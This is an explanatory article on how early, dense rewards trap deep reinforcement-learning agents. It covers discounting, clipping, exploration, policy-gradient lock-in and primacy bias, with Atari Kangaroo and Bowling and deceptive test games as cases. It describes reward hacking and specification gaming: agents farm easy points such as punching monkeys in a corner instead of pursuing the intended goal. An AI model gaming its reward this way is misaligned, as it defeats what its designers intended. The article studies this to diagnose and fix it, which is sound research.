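# Reward traps: how early, dense rewards lead deep reinforcement-learning agents away from the intended goal

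## Rewards, intended goals and what counts as a reward trap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events as a stand-in for the intended goal. A reward trap is a behaviour that earns reward easily but doesn't achieve that goal, and the agent sticks to it after finding it. The clearest documented cases come from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s.

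In one of these games, *Kangaroo*, the player guides a mother kangaroo up ladders, floor by floor, to rescue her joey, while monkeys get in the way. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) trained three standard agents on it in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*. The agents stayed in a corner of the first floor and punched monkeys, averaging about 14,000 to 15,000 points. None reached the second floor in any test run. The agents may have missed a strategy that scores more, or the points may reward the wrong behavior, and distinguishing these explanations requires some definitions.

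### States, actions and returns

Researchers describe such a game as a loop. At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, which in a video game is roughly what the screen shows. It takes an action $a_t$, such as moving left or punching. The game then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, which is often zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over an episode, which is one complete play of the game.

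The total has a name, the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the return from step $t$ onwards as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. Every further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$ once more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for 0.86 and one that lies 17 steps away for 0.84, so the shorter route comes out slightly ahead. With $\gamma = 0$ nothing counts except the next reward.

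### How an agent improves

One family of methods learns values. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses the best-looking action from then on. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards a better-informed target $y$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

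Here $s'$ is the new state, $b$ runs over the actions available there, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. Over many visits, the update carries value back from a reward to the steps that led to it. A game has far too many states to list their estimates in a table, so the Deep Q-Network (DQN) uses a neural network that reads the screen and outputs a value for each action. This kind of learning is unstable, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, credit DQN's success mainly to two devices. A replay memory lets the network train on a shuffled sample of past steps, and a separate, slowly changing copy of the network supplies the values inside the maximum.

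Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for every action, the agent plays for a while, and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage $A_t$, roughly the return that followed an action minus the return that the agent's own value estimate had predicted. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind one of the *Kangaroo* agents, also limits how far each round of training can move the policy. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

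$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A_t\right)$$

for a small number $c$. Once the ratio has left the band between $1-c$ and $1+c$ in the direction that the advantage favours, pushing it further gains nothing. Small steps keep training stable, but they also keep the search close to what the agent already does. As Murphy notes, policy-gradient methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, though only to a local optimum: a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different one would earn more.

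Neither DQN nor PPO can learn from events the agent never experiences, so the agent has to explore, which means trying actions that don't currently look best to find out where they lead. A DQN agent usually explores by taking a random action with some small probability and the highest-valued action otherwise. A PPO agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so its behaviour is already partly random. Programmers often add an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours spread-out probabilities, so that the policy takes longer to settle on the same actions.

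### The Atari setup

Most research on Atari games uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets learning agents play dozens of them. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual setup. The agent receives the screen image, 210 by 160 pixels, and responds with a joystick direction and an optional button press. Its reward is the change in the player's score since the previous step. An episode typically ends when the player loses the last life. Most researchers simplify the task by shrinking the image, stacking the last few frames to show motion, and repeating each chosen action for four or five frames.

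The designers of these games did not have learning programs in mind. Machado and colleagues count this as a strength, because experimenters cannot have biased a test that an independent party made. But it also means that the score can differ from the game's purpose. The designers meant the points for human players, who, as Toromanoff and colleagues observe, already know to climb ladders and avoid skulls, whether or not the score changes. An agent starts with only the score. Machado and colleagues warn that a high score need not indicate progress in AI, since in some games an agent can maximise it by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a human would take to be the main goal.

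The reward an agent learns from also differs from the game score. Point values vary widely between games, so many researchers use reward clipping to train on all of them with the same parameters. They limit every reward to the range from -1 to 1, so a prize of 100 points and one of 5,000 both give a reward of 1. Most agents also learn from the discounted return, while researchers report the plain sum of points. The policy with the highest clipped, discounted return may therefore not get the highest score.

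The usual evidence for a game's intended goal is its manual. The Farama Foundation, which publishes documentation for these environments, also refers readers to the manuals for details of how each game awards points. Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous. According to the foundation's *Kangaroo* page, the object of the game is to score as many points as possible while controlling the mother kangaroo to rescue her baby. An agent that punches monkeys in a corner could fit the first half of that description, but it does nothing to rescue the baby. Since the points are supposed to come in the course of a rescue, the rescue is the more reasonable reading of the intended goal.

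Papers commonly report a human-normalised score, on which 0% is random play and 100% is a human baseline that DQN's developers introduced. Toromanoff and colleagues consider that baseline to be beginner level. They looked up the world records for 58 games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on this scale. Rainbow, a much-improved descendant of DQN, had a median of about 200%. When they rescaled scores so that the world record was 100%, their own stronger version of Rainbow reached a median of 3.1%. An agent can therefore beat a beginner and still score far below what a game allows. The records are an imperfect comparison, because their holders often played for hours, whereas many published agents had to stop after 5 or 30 minutes.

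### What makes a behaviour a trap

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, calls rewards dense when the agent receives one after almost every completed action, and sparse when it receives one only after a long sequence of specific actions. Taken literally, the first definition would exclude most Atari games. In practice the terms are matters of degree, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) treats them as qualitative descriptions. A workable definition is that dense rewards arrive often, after short sequences of actions, and sparse rewards arrive rarely, after long ones. *Kangaroo* has both kinds. Punching monkeys gives dense rewards because a punch takes a moment and another monkey soon appears, while the rescue gives a sparse reward because the agent must first climb several floors.

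To count as a reward trap, a behaviour must earn easy reward, miss the intended goal, and persist through ordinary further training. An agent that punched monkeys early in training but later learned to climb the ladders would not have been trapped, because further training led it away from the punching.

This definition is stricter than common usage. Ye and colleagues use the terms "reward traps" and "early, dense rewards" without defining either. Two other papers use "trap" in senses that don't involve an intended goal. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is a lower-return policy that persists because the agent has fitted its limited internal code to the situations that policy produces. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), a "belief trap region" is a set of beliefs that an agent does not leave once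 inside, and within which it can expect no progress.

Three better-established terms overlap with "reward trap". "Deceptive reward" describes a property of the game. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) defines deceptive games as those whose reward structure leads away from an optimal policy, for example because an action that gives early reward cuts exploration short. A "local optimum" is a policy that earns at least as much reward as similar policies. It may still achieve the intended goal, so an agent that rescues the joey by a clumsy route may be at one too. "Reward hacking" means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, whether or not another policy would have earned more.

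That open point has led to a disagreement about *Kangaroo*. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) sorted Atari games by how hard they are to explore. They listed *Kangaroo*, with *Seaquest*, *Krull*, *Tutankham* and four others, under "score exploit", their label for games in which simple random exploration leads an agent to maximise the score without achieving the stated objective. Toromanoff and colleagues used *Kangaroo* as an example of poor exploration, because the agent finds easy reward on the first level and never tries for the next, where there may be more. The same behaviour is therefore a fault in the score on the first account and a failure by the agent on the second.

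### Two questions to ask of every case

An agent has suffered an optimisation failure if another policy scores higher than its own. If the best-scoring policy would not pursue the intended goal, there is a specification failure, and a better learner would not help.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, produced both failures in a world small enough to calculate. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and should reach the opposite corner, eight steps away, for a reward of 10. Each step before that costs 0.1. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode, normally with a penalty of 10. Jueng changed that penalty into a reward of 5, and in ten training runs out of ten the agent learned to walk into a pit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes are worth

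$$\text{pit: } -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) + 0.95^3 \times 5 \approx 4.0$$

$$\text{goal: } -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) + 0.95^7 \times 10 \approx 6.4$$

The goal was the better choice under the reward Jueng had written, but the agent missed it. Jueng then raised the pit's reward from 5 to 20, which made the pit route worth about 16.9. The best possible policy now walked into the pit, and so did the agent, again in all ten runs. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Pit-seeking is an optimisation failure below that value and a specification failure above it. Jueng at first mistook the 5-point case for reward hacking and now reserves that term for cases like the 20-point one. Ye and colleagues use the term more broadly, applying it to the corner-punching in *Kangaroo*.

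The two answers can combine in four ways. Suppose a courier in a game should carry a parcel across town, which takes the whole episode. A coin keeps reappearing beside the starting point, and an agent that stays there collects 100 points.

| Does a better-scoring policy exist? | Would the best-scoring policy pursue the intended goal? | Invented example | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Delivery pays 500; the agent stays by the coin for 100 | Optimisation failure |
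| No | No | Delivery pays 50; the agent stays by the coin for 100 | Specification failure |
| Yes | No | Delivery pays 50 and a fountain two streets away yields 300 in coins; the agent stays by the first coin for 100 | Both failures |
| No | Yes | Delivery pays 500; the agent delivers the parcel | Neither failure |

The two failures need different fixes. Wider exploration could help an agent that overlooks a 500-point delivery, but it can't help if delivery is worth 50 points and the coin 100, because then the point values have to change. Where both failures are present, exploration may even look successful, because the agent triples its score by moving from the coin to the fountain while still not delivering the parcel.

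A computer can work out the best policy for a grid of 25 cells, but nobody can do this for a typical Atari game, so the answers for Atari games rest on evidence of unequal strength. A single higher score under the same rules, from a person or another agent, shows that a better policy exists. Failing to find a higher score is much weaker evidence that no better policy exists. The second question is even harder to answer, because researchers can inspect only the best policy found so far, and the next record may come from a policy that behaves quite differently.

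A reward trap also differs from goal misgeneralisation because a trapped agent misses the intended goal during training itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its skills in new conditions but pursuing the wrong goal there. Their agent for the game *CoinRun* reliably reached the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. Its wrong aim showed only when they moved the coin and the agent ran to the end without it.

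## Why learning settles on the first reward it finds

In a simple example game, the agent starts at a fork. On the left is a coin it can collect every 20 steps for 1 point, which adds up to 50 points over a 1,000-step episode. On the right, a 300-step route leads to the intended goal, which is worth 60 points and ends the episode. A gate closes behind the agent whichever way it goes, so it can't do both. Because the intended goal also scores more, an agent that spends every episode on the coin is an optimisation failure. Deep reinforcement learning can produce this failure in several ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

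### Discounting and clipping

The agent may be maximising the discounted return instead of the score. Seen from the fork, the two options are then worth

$$\text{coin: } \sum_{k=1}^{50}\gamma^{20k}, \qquad \text{goal: } 60\,\gamma^{300}$$

| What the agent maximises | Coin | Goal | Goal, if clipping cuts the 60 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 50 | 60 | 1 |
| Return with discount factor 0.997 | 15.3 | 24.4 | 0.41 |
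| Return with discount factor 0.99 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.05 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight, so the 60 points shrink to 2.9. The first coin is only 20 steps away and keeps 82%. Six coins, which take 120 steps to collect, are worth more than the goal. The preference switches to the goal at a discount factor of about 0.9924. But raising the factor generally makes learning slower and harder, because it lengthens the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that still affect the agent's choices. The horizon grows from 100 to 333 between the two settings in the table.

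Reward clipping makes the coin's return higher than the goal's again, at any discount factor. It leaves the reward for each coin at 1 point but cuts the reward for the goal from 60 points to 1. Even without discounting, the coin then returns a total of 50 points, compared with 1 for the goal.

This happens in the Atari game *Bowling*, where Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents learn to avoid strikes and spares. In their account, a perfect run of strikes earns a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1. Knocking the pins down one by one earns many small rewards that clipping doesn't reduce, so it yields the most clipped reward even though it is a very poor way to bowl.

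An agent that picks the coin for these reasons has correctly learned to maximize the reward it trained on, even though it falls short on the game's score. More exploration or a longer run would therefore only make it choose the coin more reliably. It makes sense to check the discount factor and the clipping before attributing the failure to poor exploration.

### Exploration that never arrives

Even with a discount factor of 0.997, unclipped rewards, and a goal worth more than the coin, the agent may still never reach the goal.

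Say the route to the goal begins with a ladder that takes twenty "up" presses in a row, and the agent's current policy never presses up. Like many DQN agents, it makes a random move 10% of the time, choosing among the console's 18 actions. The chance of an up press on any given step is then 0.1/18, or 1 in 180, and the chance of twenty in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{180}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-45}$$

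A standard training run of 200 million frames, with each action repeated for four frames, contains 50 million decisions. The estimate is low, because six of the 18 joystick-and-button combinations include "up". If all six work on the ladder, the chance rises to about $3 \times 10^{-30}$, which is still negligible.

Learning to collect the coin made the agent far less likely to climb the ladder. An untrained agent that pressed buttons at random would be $10^{20}$ times as likely to make the climb, because each of the twenty up presses would be ten times as likely. More randomness does not help much. If half of all moves were random, the chance of making those twenty presses would be around $10^{-31}$, and the agent would move erratically for the rest of the episode.

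*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls this habit of adding random single moves "dithering" and describes it as the most widely used exploration method in the field. The paper also criticises methods borrowed from simpler problems, in which actions have no delayed consequences, because these methods encourage exploration over only a single step. In a game, an action that brings no immediate reward or information can still be worth taking if it leads to a place where the agent can learn something. Choosing actions for what they let the agent learn later is called deep exploration. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests for it with "deep sea", a grid problem of increasing size. Only one of the agents compared, which was built for efficient exploration, kept learning well as the grid grew.

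Experiments with more random exploration are consistent with the arithmetic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a Q-learning agent that got stuck while learning to adjust a setting of an evolutionary search program as the program ran. The learning curves for random-action rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% were almost indistinguishable, and with the original reward the agent's success measure never rose above 0.1.

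Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, built a maze similar to the fork example. The agent could eat one mushroom per episode, which gave reward over 25 steps. Green mushrooms were the easiest to reach and gave 0.75 per step. A blue one straight to the right gave 1.0, and a red one in the far corner gave 1.25. The agent was an improved DQN with nine separate policies built on a shared network, and it made 10% of its moves at random. All nine policies quickly learned a path to a green or blue mushroom. The five that had started with green soon switched to blue, but no policy moved on to red.

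An agent does not always stay with the first reward it finds. Random moves were enough to find a better mushroom when it was nearby, but not when it was farther away. The network was capable of learning to reach the red mushroom, since some policies did so once the experimenters added a rule that pushed the nine policies to differ. In a harder task with a small, easy reward, an ordinary DQN agent that made 1% of its moves at random earned only that reward for the entire run.

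### How policy gradients lock in

A policy-gradient agent can get stuck even when it does sample the better option now and then. The reason lies in a formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use as their starting point. Suppose the agent holds a number $\theta(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

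$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

If $V$ is the expected return, the gradient pushes each number by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, and $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The push depends on how good an action is multiplied by how often the agent takes it, so an excellent action that the agent almost never takes gets almost no push.

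Back at the fork, treat the coin and the goal as two strategies, and divide the points by 100 to keep the numbers small. The coin returns 0.5. The agent takes the goal route in 10% of its episodes, but it is a beginner there. It keeps falling off the ladder and averages only 0.1. Its average return overall is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.46$, which gives these pushes:

$$\text{goal: } 0.1 \times (0.1 - 0.46) = -0.036, \qquad \text{coin: } 0.9 \times (0.5 - 0.46) = +0.036$$

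With a step size of 1, a single update lowers the probability of trying the goal from 10% to 9.4%. After about 120 updates, the probability is 1%.

If the agent could suddenly climb well enough to collect the full 0.6, the updates would start to favour the goal. The goal route would then need about 67 updates to reach 50% if it started from 10%, and about 540 if it started from 1%. But agents improve gradually through practice, and the factor $d(s)$ makes what they learn on the ladder proportional to the time they spend there. An agent that tries the route in 1% of its episodes gets a tenth of the practice it had at 10%. Clumsy early attempts make the agent try the route less often, so it makes fewer of the later attempts that would have gone better.

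Mei and colleagues demonstrated the slowdown with three actions that give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They computed every update from exact averages, so neither bad luck nor missing data could have affected the results. In one run, the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, and it was close to always choosing the best action within 100 updates. In the other, they swapped the first two probabilities, so the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, and the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

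The problem appears in the first update of the slow run. The average reward is 0.149, so the best action gets a push of $0.01 \times 0.851 = 0.0085$ and the second-best gets $0.05 \times 0.751 = 0.038$, more than four times as much. By the time the worst action has become unlikely, the second-best has nearly all the probability. The best action's advantage is then at most 0.1, and its tiny probability makes the push even smaller. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this pattern a "gravity well", a term it credits to other work by Mei. The best action can even become less likely while its own push is positive, because probabilities must add up to 1 and another action's faster growth can reduce its share.

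The slow run did escape in the end. Mei and colleagues prove that it must, at least with exact gradients and a separate number for every state and action. For a single choice like this one, the gap to the best return after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability to which the best action ever sinks. If it sinks to 1%, the bound is 10,000 divided by $t$; at 0.1%, it is a million divided by $t$. For games with many states, the proof needs a further condition: training episodes must sometimes begin in each of the states. Mei and colleagues give an example without this condition in which learning comes to rest at an inferior policy for good. An Atari game normally begins at the same place every time, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

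Even where the guarantee holds, the wait can be absurd. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state and gave the learner every convenience: exact gradients, equal initial probabilities for all actions, and starts spread evenly over the states. Plain policy gradient still needs at least

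$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring its average shortfall down to 0.07. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The main states form a chain, and each takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. Leaving constants aside, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places further along takes 32,000, the state four places along 5.6 million, and the state six places along 13 billion.

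That theorem describes a worst case constructed to be slow, and it concerns plain policy gradients. Li and colleagues point out that PPO belongs to a different family, natural policy gradients. With exact gradients, the time these methods need does not depend on the number of states. The theorem therefore can't explain why a PPO agent stays in a corner of *Kangaroo* punching monkeys. Exact gradients, however, include the value of actions that the agent never takes, while a real PPO agent estimates advantages from its own play. Rescaling the update can't supply information about a route the agent has stopped trying.

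Mei and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus speeds up convergence considerably, because it keeps every action's probability from sinking towards zero. The bonus also changes the best policy, which becomes the softmax of the rewards divided by the bonus strength $\tau$. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a strength of 0.1, that policy picks the second-best action 27% of the time. Mei and colleagues don't consider the bonus a satisfactory solution to exploration, because it encourages variety without regard to what the agent is unsure about.

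More recent work examines what lengthens the delay. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of objectives, softmax gradient ascent on some problems stays in an inferior region for a number of updates proportional to the number of available actions. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether longer training helps. The agent watched a stream of symbols, chose about half of them itself, and received a reward at the end if the number of 1s was even. Allchin trained it with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a fairly simple policy-gradient method with a learned value estimate. It reached 67% of the best possible success rate, which is what random play achieves, and was still at 67% after five times as much training. On a related task, which rewarded binary numbers divisible by three, the same extra training raised the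 result from 51% to 95%. Neither task has an easy reward that could trap the agent, so the stall is a failure to start learning. Even so, a flat learning curve would not have shown which of the two agents would improve with more training.

### Primacy bias: early data that outweighs later data

A neural network can also fail to learn from good experience that it already has. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Overfitting means adapting so closely to particular data that the network does worse on other data.

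An experiment tested an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The agent collected 100 data points, trained on them 100,000 times, and then went back to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

Nobody trains like that in practice, so they also tried a more realistic nine updates per step. This agent performed poorly too. They then gave an untrained agent the failed agent's stored experience to start from, and it improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The data had been good enough, but the failed agent's network could no longer make use of it.

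Replay memories make the bias worse because old data has had more time to be reused. Suppose an agent stores every step and, after each new one, trains on one stored step chosen at random. By step $T$, it will have trained on the experience from step $i$ about $\ln(T/i)$ times. After a million steps, that is about 6.9 times for the thousandth step and 0.7 times for the 500,000th. Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the memory. According to *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025), resets alone are not enough because older experience still dominates the sample after each reset.

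In the fork game, primacy bias and poor exploration would both lead the agent to go left and collect the coin. Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment suggests a way to tell them apart, which is to train a fresh network on everything the stuck agent has recorded. If the fresh network learns to take the right-hand route, the problem was the old network. If it also goes for the coin, the recordings probably contain too little about the goal. The two problems make each other worse, since a network that can't improve keeps collecting the same poor data.

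Early penalties can have a similar lasting effect. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that received heavy penalties at the start of training and became overcautious. The stricter the limit on unsafe behaviour, the harder it was for them to recover from those early penalties. In the fork game, an agent that lost points for every fall from the ladder might avoid the ladder altogether, even after it had learned to climb.

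Researchers have since found primacy bias in language models, where the early experience is the text a model is trained on before any reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive a reward whenever an automatic check confirms their answer. As a small version of this setup, the researchers first trained a network on handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it further with a reward of 1 for each correct label. During this second stage, the share of images it could label correctly at least once in several attempts fell, which did not happen with a network that started from scratch. Training on the rare digits helped at first, but then the network began to forget the common ones.

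Nguyen and colleagues found that training language models on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Reward again strengthened whatever already earned it, though this is not a reward trap, since the designers want the easy problems solved too. *POPE* (2026) reports that the usual remedies do little for hard problems. The experimenters tried several ways of encouraging a small model to vary its wording on a set of hard problems. Each method made a similarly small number of them solvable, and the model's output drifted towards randomness. Larger models may be less affected. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), larger networks did better with data that arrived late, apparently because they could work around the parts already committed to the early data.

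### Games designed to deceive

In most games it is hard to tell which of these mechanisms is at work, or even what the best possible score is. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Deceptive Games* by designing small arcade games with deceptive rewards. They knew what good play looked like in each game and set a standard for it, usually a minimum score. A player that falls short has missed a better way to play, and the failure can't be blamed on points that reward the wrong thing.

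Each game exploits a shortcut that players use to save effort:

- A greed trap works on players that look only a little way ahead. In *SisterSaviour*, killing a hostage pays 2 points and rescuing one pays 1. But only a player who rescues all three hostages becomes able to defeat the enemies, who are worth 14 points each.
- A smoothness trap works on players that assume good solutions lie near other good ones. *DeceptiZelda* offers a short, safe way out for few points, and a rich route past enemies where most attempts end in death.
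- A generality trap breaks a rule that has held so far. In *WaferThinMints*, each item of food earns a point until the player has eaten nine. The tenth is fatal.

The 36 programs that Anderson and colleagues tested were planning agents, which use a forward model, a working copy of the game's rules, to simulate possible moves before choosing one. They don't learn a policy by trial and error over many episodes. Each program played each level 10 times, for a total of 360 plays per level. Only 14 plays of *SisterSaviour* met the standard for good play, and on the two levels of *DeceptiZelda* only 4 and 13 did. The programs did much better on *WaferThinMints*, with 235 good plays. When the designers added an exit that let the player win at once, the number fell to 48, because most programs took the win and left points uncollected. No program met the standard on every level. More sophisticated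 programs did not always do better. In *Butterflies*, where players lose points by finishing too quickly, a simple greedy search played well 9 times out of 10 and the top-ranked program only twice.

*Superstition in the Network* trained five A2C learning agents on each of four of these games, from different random starts, for 5 million frames each. In early tests that ran for 20 million frames, the agents usually settled within the first 2 million. For comparison, six planning agents played the same games with 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The table gives average scores over about 150 plays.

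| Game | A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeceptiCoins*, level 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| *DeceptiCoins*, level 2 | 3.79 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| *DeceptiCoins*, level 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| *Flower* | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 |
| *Invest* | 69.6 | 190.12 | 1.0 |
| *WaferThinMints* | −6.21 | 8.75 | −5.15 |

*DeceptiCoins* is a small version of the fork game. One path has gold coins at the start, the other has more coins further on, and the agent can't leave a path once it has entered. The game has three levels of increasing size, all with the same deceptive rewards, and the better coins are further away on each larger level. A2C found the better path on level 1 fairly quickly, needed several times as long on level 2, and settled on the poorer path on level 3. This fits the exploration account well, because an untrained agent on level 3 starts right next to the easy path and is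 very likely to wander into it.

In *Flower*, seeds are worth nothing when planted and grow into flowers worth up to 10 points, so the best policy is to wait for each one to mature. A2C's score rose at first, as the agent learned where the flowers were, then suddenly dropped and never recovered. The agent had found a circuit through all the flowers and was running it so fast that nothing had time to grow. Its higher scores earlier in training are enough to show that a better policy existed. Because its score fell as it became more skilled at collecting, an observer who tracked only the agent's speed would have seen steady progress.

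*Invest* reverses the usual trap by requiring the agent to give up points before it can gain more. Three bankers each take a deposit and later return a larger sum. Green turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, Red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and Blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. An untrained agent used all three by accident and scored fairly well. Training taught it to avoid the immediate loss, and its score fell as it stopped investing with Blue, then Red, then Green. It later rediscovered Green and invested only with that banker.

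Discounting explains part of this. With the common discount factor of 0.99, a Blue deposit is worth $-5 + 10 \times 0.99^{90} \approx -0.95$. But Red is worth about 1.2 and Green only 0.7, so the agent should have preferred Red. Instead, after each deposit with Green, it ran to a far corner of the map, waited, and ran back when the banker returned. All five agents learned this, though some chose the top corner and others the bottom. The run to the corner takes about as long as the deposit takes to pay out. The experimenters concluded that the agent had come to treat touching the corner as part of what produces the reward, which is the superstition in the paper's title. They suggest that it might have learned to use the slower bankers too on a map large enough for a longer walk.

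The result for *WaferThinMints* is harder to interpret. The tenth mint kills the agent and costs it 20 points, so A2C's average of −6.21 means that it died in most plays. But a waiter drops mints at random and can box the agent in, so even a good policy sometimes scores badly. The agents hurried to the room with the first mints, ate them, and then tried to avoid the rest, whereas the safe policy is to put off eating mints until near the end. They were still improving when training stopped, so more training might have fixed this.

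The planners had trouble with the same games, but their failures were less consistent. The A* planner, which searches ahead for a promising sequence of moves, had the highest score in *Flower* and one of the lowest on level 3 of *DeceptiCoins*. In *Invest*, A2C beat five of the six planners despite its pointless running. A planner goes wrong when the better reward lies beyond what it can simulate in 40 milliseconds. Anderson and colleagues note that a planner with unlimited computing power could not be deceived, because it would examine every sequence of moves. A2C has no copy of the rules to simulate moves with, so extra computing power lets it play more episodes instead. Once it has settled on a policy, most of those episodes repeat it.

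## Kangaroo: punching monkeys in a corner instead of climbing

The first level of *Kangaroo* has four floors joined by ladders. The mother kangaroo starts on the lowest floor, and her joey waits at the top left. To reach the joey, she walks right, left, and right again, climbing a ladder each time, then walks left along the top floor. Along the way, monkeys try to punch her and throw coconuts at her, and more coconuts fall from above. She also has a time limit.

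The game gives points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Only the monkeys come to the player, so an agent can keep scoring without leaving its spot.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, PPO averaged 14,592 points and DQN 14,822. C51, a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of just the average, averaged 13,854. They also ran 30 games with each method to measure how high the kangaroo climbed, and it never reached the second floor in any of the 90 games.

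One PPO agent received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, as well as the image, but it still stayed in a corner attacking monkeys and scored 14,247. Another version, in which a neural network learned to direct lower-level behaviour, got stuck in the same way and scored 10,601.

These scores are good by the field's usual measure. Toromanoff and colleagues list 54 points for random play, 3,035 for the beginner-level human baseline and 1,424,600 for the world record. PPO's 14,592 is about 490% on the human-normalised scale, but only about 1% if the world record is set as 100%.

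### Three diagnoses

Toromanoff and colleagues noticed the problem in 2019, after training Rainbow and their own stronger version of it for 200 million frames per game. They listed *Kangaroo* among the games in which an agent quickly finds a loop of small rewards and spends the whole of training on it. They blamed poor exploration and suspected that reward clipping made the problem worse by hiding any larger reward for a new level.

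In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) blamed the score instead. Their agents choose actions using a readable list of objects and the relations between them, such as the distance from the player to a ladder, so a person can trace each decision. They took the intended goal from the game's documentation, in which the mother tries to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. They called the reward "ill-defined", meaning that an agent maximising its return will not behave as intended. They argued that this is because punching monkeys brings a higher total reward than climbing to the joey. If they are right, *Kangaroo* has a specification failure, and even a perfect learner would stay in the corner.

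Ye and colleagues describe their agents as over-exploiting early reward. Their remedy doesn't change the game's points but gives the agent practice at climbing before ordinary training begins, so they don't seem to blame the score, even though they use the term "reward hacking". The remedy can last only if climbing eventually earns more than punching. Otherwise, further training on the same points should lead the agent back to punching monkeys in the corner.

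### What the scores show about behaviour

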